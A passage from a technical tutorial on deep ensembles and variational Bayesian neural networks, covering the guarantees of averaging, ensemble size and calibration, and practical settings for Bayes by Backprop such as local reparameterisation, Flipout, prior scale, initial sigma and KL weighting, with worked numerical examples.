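Sampling around one solution could change the weights a lot while barely changing the predictions. The Gaussian in the last row has the same form as a mean-field Gaussian, but Fort and colleagues fitted it to the weights' recent path during ordinary training. Its low value shows how little variety such a distribution can produce around one solution. A variational network learns its standard deviations differently and might produce more variety.

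Random starting weights contributed more to the differences than random data order, and data order had a larger effect at high learning rates. In more recent language-model experiments, *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) found that either source of randomness alone gave most of the benefit of ensembling. Varying both takes no extra computation.

### What averaging guarantees

The rule that an averaged prediction's NLL never exceeds the mean of its members' NLLs is a case of Jensen's inequality, which states that a convex function of an average is never larger than the average of the function. With −log as the function and pₘ as the probability that member m gives to the true answer, it becomes

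−log( (1/M) Σ pₘ ) ≤ (1/M) Σ ( −log pₘ )

The inequality holds on every single example, and so on any dataset, including one that has shifted. For the Brier score, the gap has an exact value:

Brier score of the average = members' average Brier score − variance of the members' probabilities, summed over classes

On the greenhouse photograph from the introduction, the three networks' average Brier score (without dividing by the number of classes) is 0.813. The variance of their predictions is 0.253, so the averaged prediction scores 0.560. When the networks disagree more, averaging gives a larger gain over the typical member, as long as the members do not get worse.

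An ensemble's best member may still score better than the ensemble, but in practice ensembles often beat all their members. McAfee and Barnes (2025) found this in *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?*, using networks that forecast El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific.

Accuracy has no such guarantee, because it is not a convex function of the probabilities. If two members of a two-class ensemble give the correct class a probability of 0.51 and a third gives it 0.01, two of the three are right, but the average over all three is only 0.34, so the ensemble is wrong. ECE has no such guarantee either. In regression, the guarantee applies to the mixture of the members' predictions, but not to the single Gaussian that summarises the mixture. If two members both predict the true value exactly, with variances of 1 and 100, their average NLL is 2.07. The mixture's NLL is 1.52, but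 the Gaussian with the same mean and variance as the mixture has an NLL of 2.88.

### Tuning the ensemble as a whole

An ensemble's loss is its members' average loss minus a disagreement term, so the best settings for one network may not be the best for the ensemble. *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* (Fredsgaard and Schmidt, 2025) measured how much this matters for image, graph, tabular and text classification, using ensembles of four or eight members.

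The choice of early stopping rule made the clearest difference. The usual practice is to stop each member when its own validation loss stops improving. Stopping all members together, based on the NLL of their averaged prediction, led to longer training and lower ensemble error and NLL on all four tasks. The individual members became overconfident in the extra time, but averaging more than compensated for this. The change takes little extra work if the members train side by side on one device.

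Choosing weight decay by the ensemble's NLL had smaller effects. It led to weaker regularisation on three of the four tasks. On the graph task it reduced the error from 19.2% to 18.5%, and on CIFAR-10 it reduced ECE from 0.009 to 0.006 but left the error about the same. It requires training a full ensemble for every candidate value, so most users can reasonably keep the weight decay that works for one network.

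Joint tuning needs validation data that no member has trained on. Holding out a different part of the data for each member lets the ensemble train on more of the data, but makes joint evaluation impossible. This approach gave the worst results for early stopping. For temperature scaling, a shared validation set of 1–5% of the data usually worked best.

### How many members

The Brier identity also describes how the benefit grows with M. If the members come from independent runs of the same training procedure, and V is the variance of their probabilities across all possible runs, then the expected Brier score is

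B(M) = B(∞) + V/M

Two members therefore provide half of the improvement that an unlimited number would give, five provide 80%, and ten 90%. This holds only approximately for NLL, but it closely matches the ImageNet results of Lakshminarayanan and colleagues. The right-hand column comes from the curve a + b/M that passes through the results for M = 1 and M = 10.

| M | Error | NLL | NLL from the curve |
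|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.2% | 0.959 | 0.959 |
| 2 | 20.5% | 0.867 | 0.865 |
| 3 | 19.7% | 0.836 | 0.833 |
| 5 | 19.1% | 0.809 | 0.808 |
| 10 | 18.7% | 0.789 | 0.789 |

Other studies find similar curves. *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (Baron, Berman and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier fits in which the removable part of the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/M^μ, with μ about 0.8 for image classifiers and just over 1 for language models. McAfee and Barnes trained ensembles of 100 networks and saw skill level off at about 10 to 20 members. *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles* (Rahaman and Thiery, 2020) reports that performance levels off at about 15 members for a classifier with only 1,000 training images.

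Because of this regularity, an engineer can predict the benefit of a larger ensemble after training only two members. On ImageNet, the second member reduced NLL by 0.092, which suggests that an unlimited ensemble would reduce it by about 0.184 and five members by about 0.147. The measured reduction with five was 0.150. Going from five members to ten doubles the compute needed for training and prediction, and adds about another tenth of an unlimited ensemble's improvement. Five is a sensible default, but ten is worthwhile when small improvements matter a great deal.

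The measured disagreement between ensemble members grows with the number of members, M, just as it grows with the number of weight samples in a variational network. Multiplying it by M/(M − 1) roughly corrects for this, so ensembles of different sizes can be compared.

### More members or one larger network

The computation for five members could instead go into one larger network. *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2022) compared an ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks with a single wider network of similar accuracy. Both had a Brier score of 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and 0.210 on a newer test set collected in the same way. Their gains over a single ResNet-18 also tended to occur on the same images, with a correlation of 0.81 on the original test set and 0.76 on the newer one.

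They also tested whether ensembles are unusually robust to dataset shift. Across a large collection of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet classifiers, a single network's performance on ordinary test data largely predicts its performance on shifted data. Ensembles followed the same trend, so an ensemble does better than its members under shift, but no better than a single network that performs equally well on ordinary data.

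Theory supports this view in a simplified case. Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024) proved in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* that an infinite ensemble of sufficiently large random-feature models makes the same predictions as one infinitely wide model. Finite ensembles quickly approach a single model with the same number of parameters. However, random-feature models train only their output layer, so the proof does not cover ensembles whose members learn different features.

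Later work on language models found an exception when training data are limited. A larger network overfits sooner, while extra members usually reduce overfitting. *Pre-training under infinite compute* held the data fixed and found that an ensemble of three small models reached a lower loss than the estimated limit for a single model of any size. Baron and colleagues trained on 100 million tokens (word fragments). With an earlier recipe for single models, the loss reached a minimum of 3.35 and then rose as computation increased. Their recipe, which includes ensembles, reached 3.27 with the same computation and less than 3.20 with ten times as much. Better-tuned learning rates and weight decay account for part of that gain, but adding members kept the loss falling at large amounts of computation.

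Whether to widen a single network or train an ensemble also depends on how large the single network can be. *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (2026) found that, with fixed data, widening one model worked better at low budgets and ensembling worked better at higher ones. When the single model could be sixteen times wider and ensembles were limited to 32 members, the widest single model performed better than the ensembles at large budgets.

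If only the quality of the averaged probabilities matters, an engineer with plenty of data and the time to design and tune a larger network should therefore try the larger network first. Adding ensemble members is the better choice if data is limited or the engineer already has a well-tuned network. Abe and colleagues themselves call ensembling a reliable way to improve a network, and note that training one network to match an ensemble is not always easy.

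A single network cannot provide a disagreement score, but researchers dispute how much this matters. Abe and colleagues grouped images by the ensemble members' average uncertainty and found almost the same disagreement on ordinary and shifted data within each group, which suggests that disagreement adds little information about shift. By contrast, McAfee and Barnes trained on simulated climates from 1850 to 1949 and tested on simulations of a warming future. They found that disagreement rose with the errors, even where the members' own uncertainty gave little indication of them. The usefulness of disagreement therefore needs testing on each task.

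### When the members are too alike

Disagreement among ensemble members cannot reveal an error that they all share. Chavare (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates*, trained ten networks on 85 simulated crashes of a car bumper beam to predict how far one point on it would move. Intervals of two standard deviations should have contained the true position about 95% of the time, but did so only 42% of the time. In two of the five test crashes, coverage was just 5% and 6%, because nine of the ten members agreed almost perfectly and were wrong in the same direction. Five crashes are a small test, but the intervals were clearly too narrow because the networks had no variance output, which left disagreement as the only source of uncertainty. A variance output would have widened the intervals wherever the training errors were large, though it might still have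 missed a bias that appears only on new designs.

Members are especially likely to be too alike when they all start from one pre-trained model, because they then differ mainly in data order and any newly added layers. *How Good is a Single Basin?* (2024) describes an earlier finding that runs splitting after a certain point early in training, with different data orders from then on, end up in the same low-loss region of weight space. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, trained small language models that shared part of their training before branching. The later the models branched, the less they disagreed, and the decline followed a power law. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues expect the same weakness in ensembles of LoRA adapters, which are small trainable additions to one base model.

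Two simple measurements can detect this problem. One is how far the ensemble's NLL on held-out data falls below the members' average. If the gap is very small, the members are making nearly the same predictions. The other is the share of inputs on which two members choose different classes. Two ten-class networks with 90% accuracy and independent errors would disagree on 18.9% of inputs, according to a formula from Fort and colleagues. Real networks stay below that, but a value of 1% or 2% would mean that the second member contributes very little. The remedy is to branch earlier or to use models from separate pre-training runs. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also built ensembles from similar-sized models of two releases, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3.

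Separately trained members still share some errors because their common design limits what they can represent. In one family of language models, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that a tenfold increase in model size reduced disagreement between members by about 31% and reduced the error that the ensemble could not remove by about 42%. Disagreement therefore accounts for a larger share of the remaining error in bigger models, but it still underestimates the total.

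### Calibrating after averaging

Averaging makes predictions less confident, because the highest probability in an averaged prediction cannot exceed the average of the members' highest probabilities. Accuracy usually rises at the same time, so averaging helps when the members are overconfident but worsens calibration when they are already well calibrated. Rahaman and Thiery showed the effect on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. They used temperature scaling, which adjusts a trained classifier's confidence with a single number, the temperature.

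| | Accuracy | ECE | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single networks | 70.8% | 9.8% | 1.17 |
| Their average | 78.4% | 5.9% | 0.782 |
| Single networks after temperature scaling | 70.8% | 2.1% | 1.07 |
| Average of the scaled networks | 78.4% | 13.2% | 0.859 |
| Average first, then temperature scaling | 78.4% | 3.4% | 0.770 |

The scaled networks were right about 71% of the time, and their average confidence was about the same. Averaging their predictions could not raise that confidence, but it raised accuracy to 78%, so the ensemble was underconfident by at least five points. Members can also be well calibrated or underconfident without scaling, for instance after training with mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels. With 1,000 training images and mixup, ECE rose from 7.3% for one network to 13.9% for an ensemble of fifteen, although the Brier score improved.

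The remedy is to average first and calibrate afterwards. Temperature scaling raises each averaged probability to the power 1/τ and divides by the sum, so that the results sum to one. A temperature τ below 1 makes the prediction more confident. For example, τ = 0.5 turns (0.60, 0.30, 0.10) into (0.78, 0.20, 0.02). The top class never changes, so accuracy stays the same. The user chooses the τ that gives the lowest NLL on validation data, and searching over a hundred values is enough. In Rahaman and Thiery's experiments the best τ was always below 1, which confirms that the averages were underconfident.

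Fredsgaard and Schmidt likewise found that scaling each CIFAR-10 member separately made the ensemble's ECE worse. A single temperature shared by all members, chosen to minimise the ensemble's NLL, worked about as well as scaling after averaging. It improved ECE on three of their four tasks but could worsen it on the graph task, so it is worth checking ECE on separate data before adopting the new temperature. Temperature scaling did not significantly improve ensembles that had already used joint early stopping.

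## Setting up variational training

Variational training needs several settings that ordinary training does not, and poor choices can stop the network from learning. These settings are easier to choose after working through a single training step.

### One step of Bayes by Backprop

For each weight, Bayes by Backprop stores the mean μ and an unrestricted number ρ, from which it computes σ = log(1 + exp ρ), so that σ is always positive. One training step then runs as follows:

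1. Draw a standard normal number ε for every weight and set w = μ + σε.
2. Run a minibatch through the network with these weights. The loss is the NLL summed over the minibatch, plus the KL term divided by K, the number of minibatches in the training set.
3. Use ordinary backpropagation to find g, the derivative of the summed NLL with respect to w.
4. Convert g into gradients for μ and ρ.
5. Subtract the learning rate times each gradient, or pass the gradients to an optimiser such as Adam.

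For a Gaussian prior with mean zero and standard deviation s, the gradients are

gradient for μ = g + μ/(K s²)

gradient for ρ = [ gε + (σ/s² − 1/σ)/K ] × 1/(1 + exp(−ρ))

Dividing by K makes the KL term count once per epoch. Many programs average the NLL over the minibatch instead of summing it, so they must divide the KL term by the number of training examples. The formulas above use the exact KL term. Blundell and colleagues estimated it from the sampled weights, which also works for priors without a closed-form KL term. They found that neither version performed better where both were possible.

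Suppose a model predicts that a seedling grows w centimetres a week, with a noise variance of 1. The weight w starts at μ = 0.5 and σ = 0.1, so ρ = −2.252. The prior has s = 1, and K = 10. The minibatch contains one seedling that grew 1.0 cm in one week and another that grew 1.6 cm in two weeks.

If ε = 1.5, the sampled weight is 0.65 and the predictions are 0.65 and 1.30, which are too low by 0.35 and 0.30. Leaving out a constant, the summed NLL is 0.106 and the KL term's share is 1.93/10 = 0.193, so the loss is 0.30. The derivative g is −0.35 × 1 − 0.30 × 2 = −0.95. Then

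gradient for μ = −0.95 + 0.05 = −0.90

gradient for ρ = [ −0.95 × 1.5 − 0.99 ] × 0.095 = −0.230

With a learning rate of 0.01, μ rises to 0.509 and ρ to −2.250, which raises σ to 0.1002.

The table compares this step with one on the same minibatch where the draw is ε = −1.5, and with the average over all possible draws.

| | ε = 1.5 | ε = −1.5 | Average over all ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled weight | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
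| g | −0.95 | −2.45 | −1.70 |
| Gradient for μ | −0.90 | −2.40 | −1.65 |
| Gradient for ρ | −0.230 | 0.256 | −0.047 |

Both draws move μ in the right direction, but the second moves ρ in the wrong direction. Over all draws, the gradient for μ has a standard deviation of 0.5, less than a third of its average size. The gradient for ρ has a standard deviation of 0.18, almost four times its average size, mainly because it multiplies g by ε, which is negative half the time. A variational network therefore learns its means much more easily than its standard deviations.

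### Why larger minibatches leave some of the noise

In ordinary training, a larger minibatch gives a more accurate gradient because the peculiarities of individual examples average out. Noise from sampling the weights doesn't average out if the whole minibatch shares one weight sample, because a weight that is drawn too high is too high for every example.

Kingma, Salimans and Welling (2015), in *Variational Dropout and the Local Reparameterization Trick*, expressed this as a formula. Let Lᵢ be the log-likelihood of example i under the sampled weights, N the number of training examples and B the minibatch size. The estimated log-likelihood of the whole training set has variance

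N² × [ Var(Lᵢ)/B + (B − 1)/B × Cov(Lᵢ, Lⱼ) ]

The first term shrinks as B grows. The second contains the covariance between two examples in the same minibatch, and it approaches a constant. Each component of the gradient has a variance of the same form. If Var(Lᵢ) is 1 and the covariance is only 0.01, the part in brackets is:

| Minibatch size | Shared weight sample | Separate weight sample for each example |
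|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.109 | 0.100 |
| 100 | 0.020 | 0.010 |
| 1,000 | 0.011 | 0.001 |
| 10,000 | 0.010 | 0.0001 |

With a shared sample, going from 1,000 examples to 10,000 takes ten times the computation and reduces the variance by less than a tenth.

Drawing separate weights for each example would remove the covariance, but a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 units would need a million random numbers per example. Using separate weights would also replace one large matrix product with many small ones, which are inefficient on GPUs. In experiments by Kingma and colleagues, an epoch took 1,635 seconds this way, compared with 7.4 seconds for the method they proposed.

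### Local reparameterisation and Flipout

The method of Kingma and colleagues, local reparameterisation, relies on the fact that weights affect the loss only through the weighted sums that enter each unit. If the weights are independent Gaussians, each sum is Gaussian too, so the program can sample the sum directly. For inputs aᵢ, a unit's sum has

mean = Σ aᵢμᵢ  and  variance = Σ aᵢ²σᵢ²

For example, with inputs 1 and 2, means 0.5 and −0.2, and standard deviations 0.1 and 0.2, the sum has mean 0.1 and variance 0.01 + 0.16 = 0.17. The program draws one number from such a Gaussian for each unit and example, so a layer of 1,000 units needs 1,000 random numbers per example instead of a million. Computing the variances requires a second matrix product.

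Kingma and colleagues measured gradient variance in a digit classifier with three hidden layers and minibatches of 1,000. Its weight noise was Gaussian and independent, with a size tied to that of each weight. These are the results for the top layer:

| Source of the noise | After 10 epochs | After 100 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| One weight sample per minibatch | 49,000 | 4,300 |
| One weight sample per example | 14,000 | 2,600 |
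| Local reparameterisation | 7,800 | 1,200 |
| No weight noise | 2,800 | 59 |

Local reparameterisation gives lower gradient variance than separate weight samples because fewer random numbers influence each gradient, which makes the effect of each one easier to detect. But late in training, the variance is still about 20 times what it would be without weight noise.

The method is exact only for fully connected layers. A convolutional layer applies the same weights at many positions in an image, so one weight sample produces correlated noise across those positions. Sampling the noise separately at each position ignores this correlation and biases the gradient.

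In *Flipout*, Wen, Vicol and colleagues (2018) proposed a remedy that also works for convolutional and recurrent layers. The program draws one set of perturbations ΔW for the minibatch, as in the basic method. It then gives each example its own random signs, sᵢ for each input and rⱼ for each unit, and perturbs that example's weights by ΔWᵢⱼ × sᵢ × rⱼ. If ΔWᵢⱼ is 0.03, the perturbation is +0.03 for about half the examples and −0.03 for the rest. Because a Gaussian centred on zero is symmetric, each example's weights still have the right distribution.

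The signs make it possible to compute a whole layer with two ordinary matrix products:

output = xW̄ + ((x ∘ s) ΔW) ∘ r

Here W̄ contains the means and ∘ multiplies element by element. A training step takes about twice as long as with a shared sample, unless the hardware can run the two products in parallel. All examples still share the sizes of the perturbations, which leaves a little covariance. Wen and colleagues could not detect its effect in minibatches of up to about 8,000 examples. With a shared sample, the variance stopped falling once minibatches reached a size between 100 and 1,000.

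| Method | Random draws for a 1,000 × 1,000 layer | Matrix products | Suitable layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared sample | 1 million | 1 | All |
| Local reparameterisation | 1,000 per example | 2 | Fully connected |
| Flipout | 1 million, plus 2,000 signs per example | 2 | Fully connected, convolutional, recurrent |

With minibatches of 8,192, Flipout needed about a third as many training steps as sharing one weight sample across the minibatch. Each Flipout step takes twice as long, so training was about 1.5 times as fast. The gain should be smaller with small minibatches, where differences between examples cause most of the gradient noise. A shared sample may be good enough for minibatches well below 100.

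Flipout can fail in models that must run twice with the same weights. In *Bayesian Neural Networks Versus Deep Ensembles for Uncertainty Quantification*, Farris, Artrith and colleagues (2025) trained networks to predict the energy of a group of atoms, then derived the forces on the atoms in a second pass. Their software reused the weight samples in the second pass but drew new random signs, so the energy and the forces came from different weights. They did not use Flipout in the models trained on forces.

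### Which weights are uncertain, and the prior's scale

Most of a network's parameters are in its weight matrices and convolution kernels. Biases and normalisation parameters can stay ordinary numbers, which leaves fewer sources of noise to debug. *Bayesian Deep Learning for Convective Initiation Nowcasting Uncertainty Estimation* (2025), a study of forecasting where storms will form, made all the convolutional and fully connected layers of a ResNet variational. Starting with the output layer alone is sensible on a first attempt. If that fails, the code probably has an error, because one noisy layer is rarely hard to train.

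A common default for the prior's standard deviation, s, is 1, but this is very wide for a large layer. *Radial Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) measured the initial gradients of a 3 × 3 convolutional layer with 512 channels and found that their variance exploded once σ passed about 0.3. Because the KL term pulls every σ towards s, setting s = 1 pulls σ well into that region, as *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022) points out. That thesis also tested whether gradient noise itself does harm, by training with only the weight samples that fell near their means. This biases the gradient but makes it less noisy, and the networks performed better than correctly sampled ones that started from σ = 0.12.

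A prior with s = 1/√n, where n is the number of inputs to a unit, keeps the sums entering each unit at a moderate size. It also penalises large means more than s = 1 does. In a layer with 1,000 inputs, a mean of 0.1 on one weight adds 5 nats to the KL term under s = 1/√1,000, compared with 0.005 under s = 1. Neither value is right for every network, so s needs tuning. Farris and colleagues found that the best values for the mean-field Gaussian were between 0.17 and 0.39 in their small networks, which had 15 units in each hidden layer.

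It is safer to start with a fixed prior than to let training adjust it. Blundell and colleagues tried adjusting the prior during training and got worse results. A prior has few parameters, so it quickly adapts to the poor weights at the start of training and then penalizes moving away from them. Rossi, Michiardi and Filippone (2018), in *Good Initializations of Variational Bayes for Deep Models*, did adjust the prior's variances when they trained AlexNet, an older image classifier, because the KL term completely dominated the loss.

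### The starting σ

The variance formula for local reparameterisation shows why a σ that suits a narrow layer can add too much noise to a wide one. Suppose a unit has n inputs of typical size 1, and all its weights have the same σ. The noise in its sum has variance nσ² and standard deviation σ√n. Ordinary initialisation draws the means with variance about 1/n, so the signal has a standard deviation of about 1 whatever the width. The table gives the noise for three widths. The last, 4,608, is the number of inputs to a unit in a 3 × 3 convolution over 512 channels.

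| Starting σ | 100 inputs | 1,000 inputs | 4,608 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3.0 | 9.5 | 20.4 |
| 0.1 | 1.0 | 3.2 | 6.8 |
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.07 |

A starting σ of 0.1 makes the noise in the widest layer almost seven times as large as the signal. This value is the default in NumPyro, a Python library for probabilistic models, according to *The Curious Case of the Default Settings* (2026).

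The remedy is to set σ = η/√n, so that the noise is a fraction η of the signal in every layer. For a related method that splits each weight matrix into two smaller ones, *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) recommends starting each standard deviation at 0.1 or 0.01 of the typical size of the means. Deep networks need the lower value because every layer adds noise. If we ignore non-linearities, the noise variance after L layers is (1 + η²)^L − 1 times the signal variance. For 50 layers, that is 64% with η = 0.1 and 0.5% with η = 0.01.

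A very small initial σ can take a long time to grow. When σ is small, ρ is close to log σ, so raising σ from 0.001 to 0.01 means raising ρ by 2.3. Adam typically moves a parameter by no more than about the learning rate in one step. At a learning rate of 0.0001, the change takes at least 23,000 steps, or 59 epochs on CIFAR-10 with minibatches of 128. If training stops earlier, σ mostly reflects its starting value instead of the data.

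The means also need sensible initial values. Rossi and colleagues compared six initialisations on LeNet-5. The three that set every mean to zero, differing only in σ, all failed to converge. With zero means, each step samples an almost unrelated random network, so the gradients give the means little consistent direction and the KL term pulls the distribution back to the prior. Two methods that used random orthogonal matrices as means did converge, even with σ = 1/√n, although training used 16 weight samples per step. The sixth method, which Rossi and colleagues proposed, fits a Bayesian linear regression to each layer in turn. It gave the best results but takes more work to implement, and its computation grows with the cube of the number of units in a layer.

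### Learning rates and training samples

Training with noisy gradients usually needs a smaller learning rate. When Farris and colleagues tuned both methods on the same data, the best learning rates were between 0.00002 and 0.00005 for variational networks with local reparameterisation, and between 0.001 and 0.0085 for deep ensembles. These networks were very small, so the exact values may not apply to larger ones, but a search for variational training should extend well below the rate that suits the ordinary network. Blundell and colleagues searched learning rates from 0.001 down to 0.00001.

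The same learning rate rarely suits both μ and ρ. If the means come from a trained network, they need only small corrections, while ρ may still have to move by several units. Placing ρ in its own parameter group, with a learning rate perhaps ten times higher, lets σ adapt without disturbing the means. The gradient for ρ is also noisier, so this higher rate should decay towards the end of training.

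Using more weight samples per step reduces the noise from the weights proportionally, but increases computation at the same rate. Blundell and colleagues tried 1, 2, 5 and 10 samples. When Farris and colleagues tuned the number of samples with local reparameterisation, one was best in every case. One sample is a good default for either remedy, with more reserved for runs that are still unstable at a low learning rate.

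### Starting from a trained network

Many of these difficulties are smaller if the means start from an ordinary trained network. Krishnan, Subedar and Tickoo (2019), in *Specifying Weight Priors in Bayesian Deep Neural Networks with Empirical Bayes*, set each μ to the trained weight and each σ to a fixed fraction δ of that weight's absolute value. If a unit's inputs are uncorrelated, the noise in its sum is then δ times the signal, whatever the width. They also centred the prior on the trained weights, with s = 1. These are some of their validation accuracies:

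| Data and network | Ordinary network | Variational, random start | Variational, trained start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, LeNet | 99.4% | 99.3% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-56 | 92.6% | 89.6% | 92.7% |
| City sounds, VGGish | 81.7% | 14.3% | 81.9% |
| Video of human actions, ResNet-101 | 85.1% | 2.9% | 86.7% |

The random start did little harm in the small digit network and lowered accuracy by three percentage points in ResNet-56. In the last two networks, which have more than 140 million parameters each, it left accuracy close to chance (10% for the sounds and 1% for the videos).

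The experiment changed the starting point and the prior together, so it does not show which helped. This matters because a prior centred on the trained weights uses the training data twice, once in the prior and once in the likelihood, and no longer penalises those weights for being large. The resulting uncertainty may be too low. Krishnan and colleagues cite earlier work that started from trained means but kept a prior centred on zero, which avoids this problem but was tested only on small digit classifiers. Starting from trained weights also begins the search around one solution, and sampling near a single solution produced little variety in the experiments by Fort and colleagues. Even so, it is the most reliable way to get a large variational network to train, and it takes little extra work for an engineer who already has the ordinary network.

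### Batch normalisation

Many image classifiers use batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's values to mean 0 and variance 1. It uses the current minibatch's mean and variance during training, and running averages collected during training for prediction. In a variational network, the right averages depend on the weight sample. Suppose a unit's values have variance 4 under one sample and 16 under another. The running average is about 10, so at prediction time the layer's output has a standard deviation of 0.63 under the first sample and 1.26 under the second, when both should be 1. Later layers then receive inputs on a different scale from those in training.

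*Tubular Riemannian Laplace Approximations for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) reports this problem in a different approximate Bayesian method, where sampled networks generalised poorly when they reused the trained network's stored averages. The remedy was to run training data through each sampled network, without shuffling or augmentation, and recompute the averages. Applying this remedy to a variational network means drawing the weight samples in advance and storing one set of averages for each.

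Mukhoti, Dokania and colleagues proved in *On Batch Normalisation for Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2020) that batch normalisation does not change the optimum of the ELBO, so the objective does not cause the problem. For a new network, the simplest solution is group normalisation, which computes its statistics within each example and stores none of them. Ovadia and colleagues also modified their ResNet before training it variationally.

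### Symptoms to monitor

Most failures can go unnoticed in the total loss, so it is more useful to log the NLL and the KL term separately, along with the mean and maximum of σ and of |μ|/σ in each layer. *Bootstrap Your Own Variance* (2023) tracked these layer statistics and found that different priors led to very different values of σ but similar values of |μ|/σ, so the ratio is better for comparing runs. A second validation score, computed with every weight set to its mean, helps to locate the fault.

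- The loss stays at chance. For ten balanced classes, this is an NLL of log 10 = 2.30. If accuracy is good with the weights at their means but poor with sampled weights, σ is too large. If both are poor, the network has learned nothing, and the next test is to fix σ near zero. The network should then train like an ordinary one, and if it doesn't, the fault lies elsewhere in the code.
- The NLL rises while the total loss falls. *Radial Bayesian Neural Networks* shows this in a classifier of eye photographs. As σ grew, the part of the loss that depends on the prior fell faster than the fit worsened, and the gradient noise rose sharply after about 150 epochs. Kingma and colleagues likewise found that training rarely escapes from very large noise, and they capped σ at the absolute value of μ.
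- σ never moves. The usual causes are a low learning rate for ρ or a short run. *The k-tied Normal Distribution* (2020) checked for this in a ResNet-18 by plotting the average σ of several layers, which was still changing late in a run of about 700 epochs.
- σ returns to the prior in every layer. This happened to the zero-mean starts of Rossi and colleagues, so the starting values are the first thing to check. If they are sound, the network may simply be too wide for its data. In *Wide Mean-Field Variational Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data* (2021), the learned means and standard deviations moved closer to the prior as width increased.
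- σ shrinks to zero. If this happens everywhere, the KL term is probably too weak, often because the code divides it twice. If it happens only in the weights leaving certain hidden units, and their means also go to zero, the network is switching those units off. *Overpruning in Variational Bayesian Neural Networks* (2018) saw this even when the means started at the true weights with a small σ, so a better start may not prevent it.
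- Some random seeds fail. Farris and colleagues found their variational networks more sensitive to the seed than their ensembles, although each ensemble averaged five networks, which by itself reduces the variation. A setting that works once therefore needs at least two more seeds before anyone relies on it, and the failed runs count towards the cost of tuning.

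## Weighing fit to the data against the KL term

The ELBO adds up the log-likelihood of all N training examples but subtracts the KL term only once. Dividing by N and reversing the sign gives the loss per training example:

loss = NLL + KL/N

Here the NLL is an average over weight samples as well as examples. Every extra weight can add to the KL term, but a classifier's NLL cannot fall below zero. In a network with far more weights than training examples, the KL term can therefore exceed any reduction in NLL from a better fit.

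### Dividing by the right number

In minibatch training, the right divisor for the KL term depends on whether the code averages or sums the NLL, and the two cases are easy to confuse. Suppose 50,000 training examples are split into 500 minibatches of 100. The first two rows below are correct, and the others are mistakes.

| NLL over the minibatch | KL term in the code | Effective weight on the KL term |
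|---|---|---|
| Average | KL/50,000 | 1 |
| Sum | KL/500 | 1 |
| Average | KL/500 | 100 |
| Average | KL | 50,000 |
| Sum | KL/50,000 | 0.01 |

None of these mistakes produces an error message. If the KL weight is much too large, the network learns nothing, which is easy to notice. If it is too small, accuracy often improves, but the sampled network weights become so similar that their disagreement means little. Published code has contained such errors. *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* (Wenzel, Roth and colleagues, 2020) lists two papers on sampling methods whose code accidentally sharpened the posterior by a factor of √N. With 50,000 examples, that is like counting each one 224 times.

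One way to test the code is to compute the loss over the whole training set twice with the same set of sampled weights, first in minibatches of 50 and then in minibatches of 200. The loss per example should be the same both times.

Another scaling error is easy to miss in regression code. If the noise variance is 0.01, the NLL contains the squared error divided by 0.02. Using the plain squared error instead makes the data term 50 times too small, which has the same effect as multiplying the KL term by 50.

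### Why a million weights can cost more than the data repay

Under a standard normal prior, a weight with mean 0 and σ = 0.1 has a KL divergence of log 10 + 0.005 − 0.5 = 1.81 nats. A million such weights have a total KL divergence of 1.81 million nats, or 36 nats per example when N = 50,000. Guessing among ten equally common classes gives a loss of log 10 = 2.30 nats per example. A network with these weights therefore has a far worse ELBO than one that has learned nothing, even if it classifies every image perfectly.

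A network with an NLL of 0.1 per example has a lower total loss than guessing only if its KL term is below (2.30 − 0.10) × 50,000 = 110,000 nats, or 0.11 nats per weight. If every weight has mean 0 and contributes equally to the KL term, σ must be at least about 0.69. In a unit with 1,000 inputs of typical size 1, the noise in the weighted sum then has a standard deviation of 22, compared with about 1 for the signal at the usual starting weights. Alternatively, 61,000 weights can have σ = 0.1 while the other 939,000 stay at the prior, but this works only if the network can block the noise from the 939,000.

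The same pressure acts on each weight separately. Suppose that moving a weight by δ from its best value raises the average NLL by hδ²/2, so that h measures the curvature of the loss. The ELBO is then highest when

1/σ² = 1/s² + N × h

where s is the prior's standard deviation. With s = 1 and N = 50,000, a weight needs a curvature of about 0.002 to reach σ = 0.1. At a hundredth of that curvature, σ is 0.71. In a large network most weights have very low curvature, so their σ grows towards s and adds noise to the units they feed. Later layers can then make less use of those units. Their means improve the fit less but still cost μ²/(2s²) each, so they shrink towards zero as well.

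Harvey, Petrov and Hughes (2025), in *Learning Hyperparameters via a Data-Emphasized Variational Objective*, derived how adding weights changes the best variance in regression on fixed features, with one σ shared by all D weights and a standard normal prior. If C is the sum of N × h over the weights, the best variance is D/(C + D). With C = 2,000, it is 0.33 for 1,000 weights and 0.98 for 100,000. They also trained a ResNet-50, pre-trained on ImageNet, on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. The KL term fell towards zero during training, the fit to the data did not visibly improve, and accuracy was 28.6%. With more emphasis on the data, the same design reached 87.3%.

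### Hidden units that switch off

Ignoring the units fed by weights at the prior blocks the noise from those weights with the smallest KL penalty. In *Overpruning in Variational Bayesian Neural Networks*, Trippe and Turner found this in a network with 50 hidden units trained on Boston house prices. In 39 of the units, the outgoing weight was almost certainly zero and all the incoming weights had returned to the prior.

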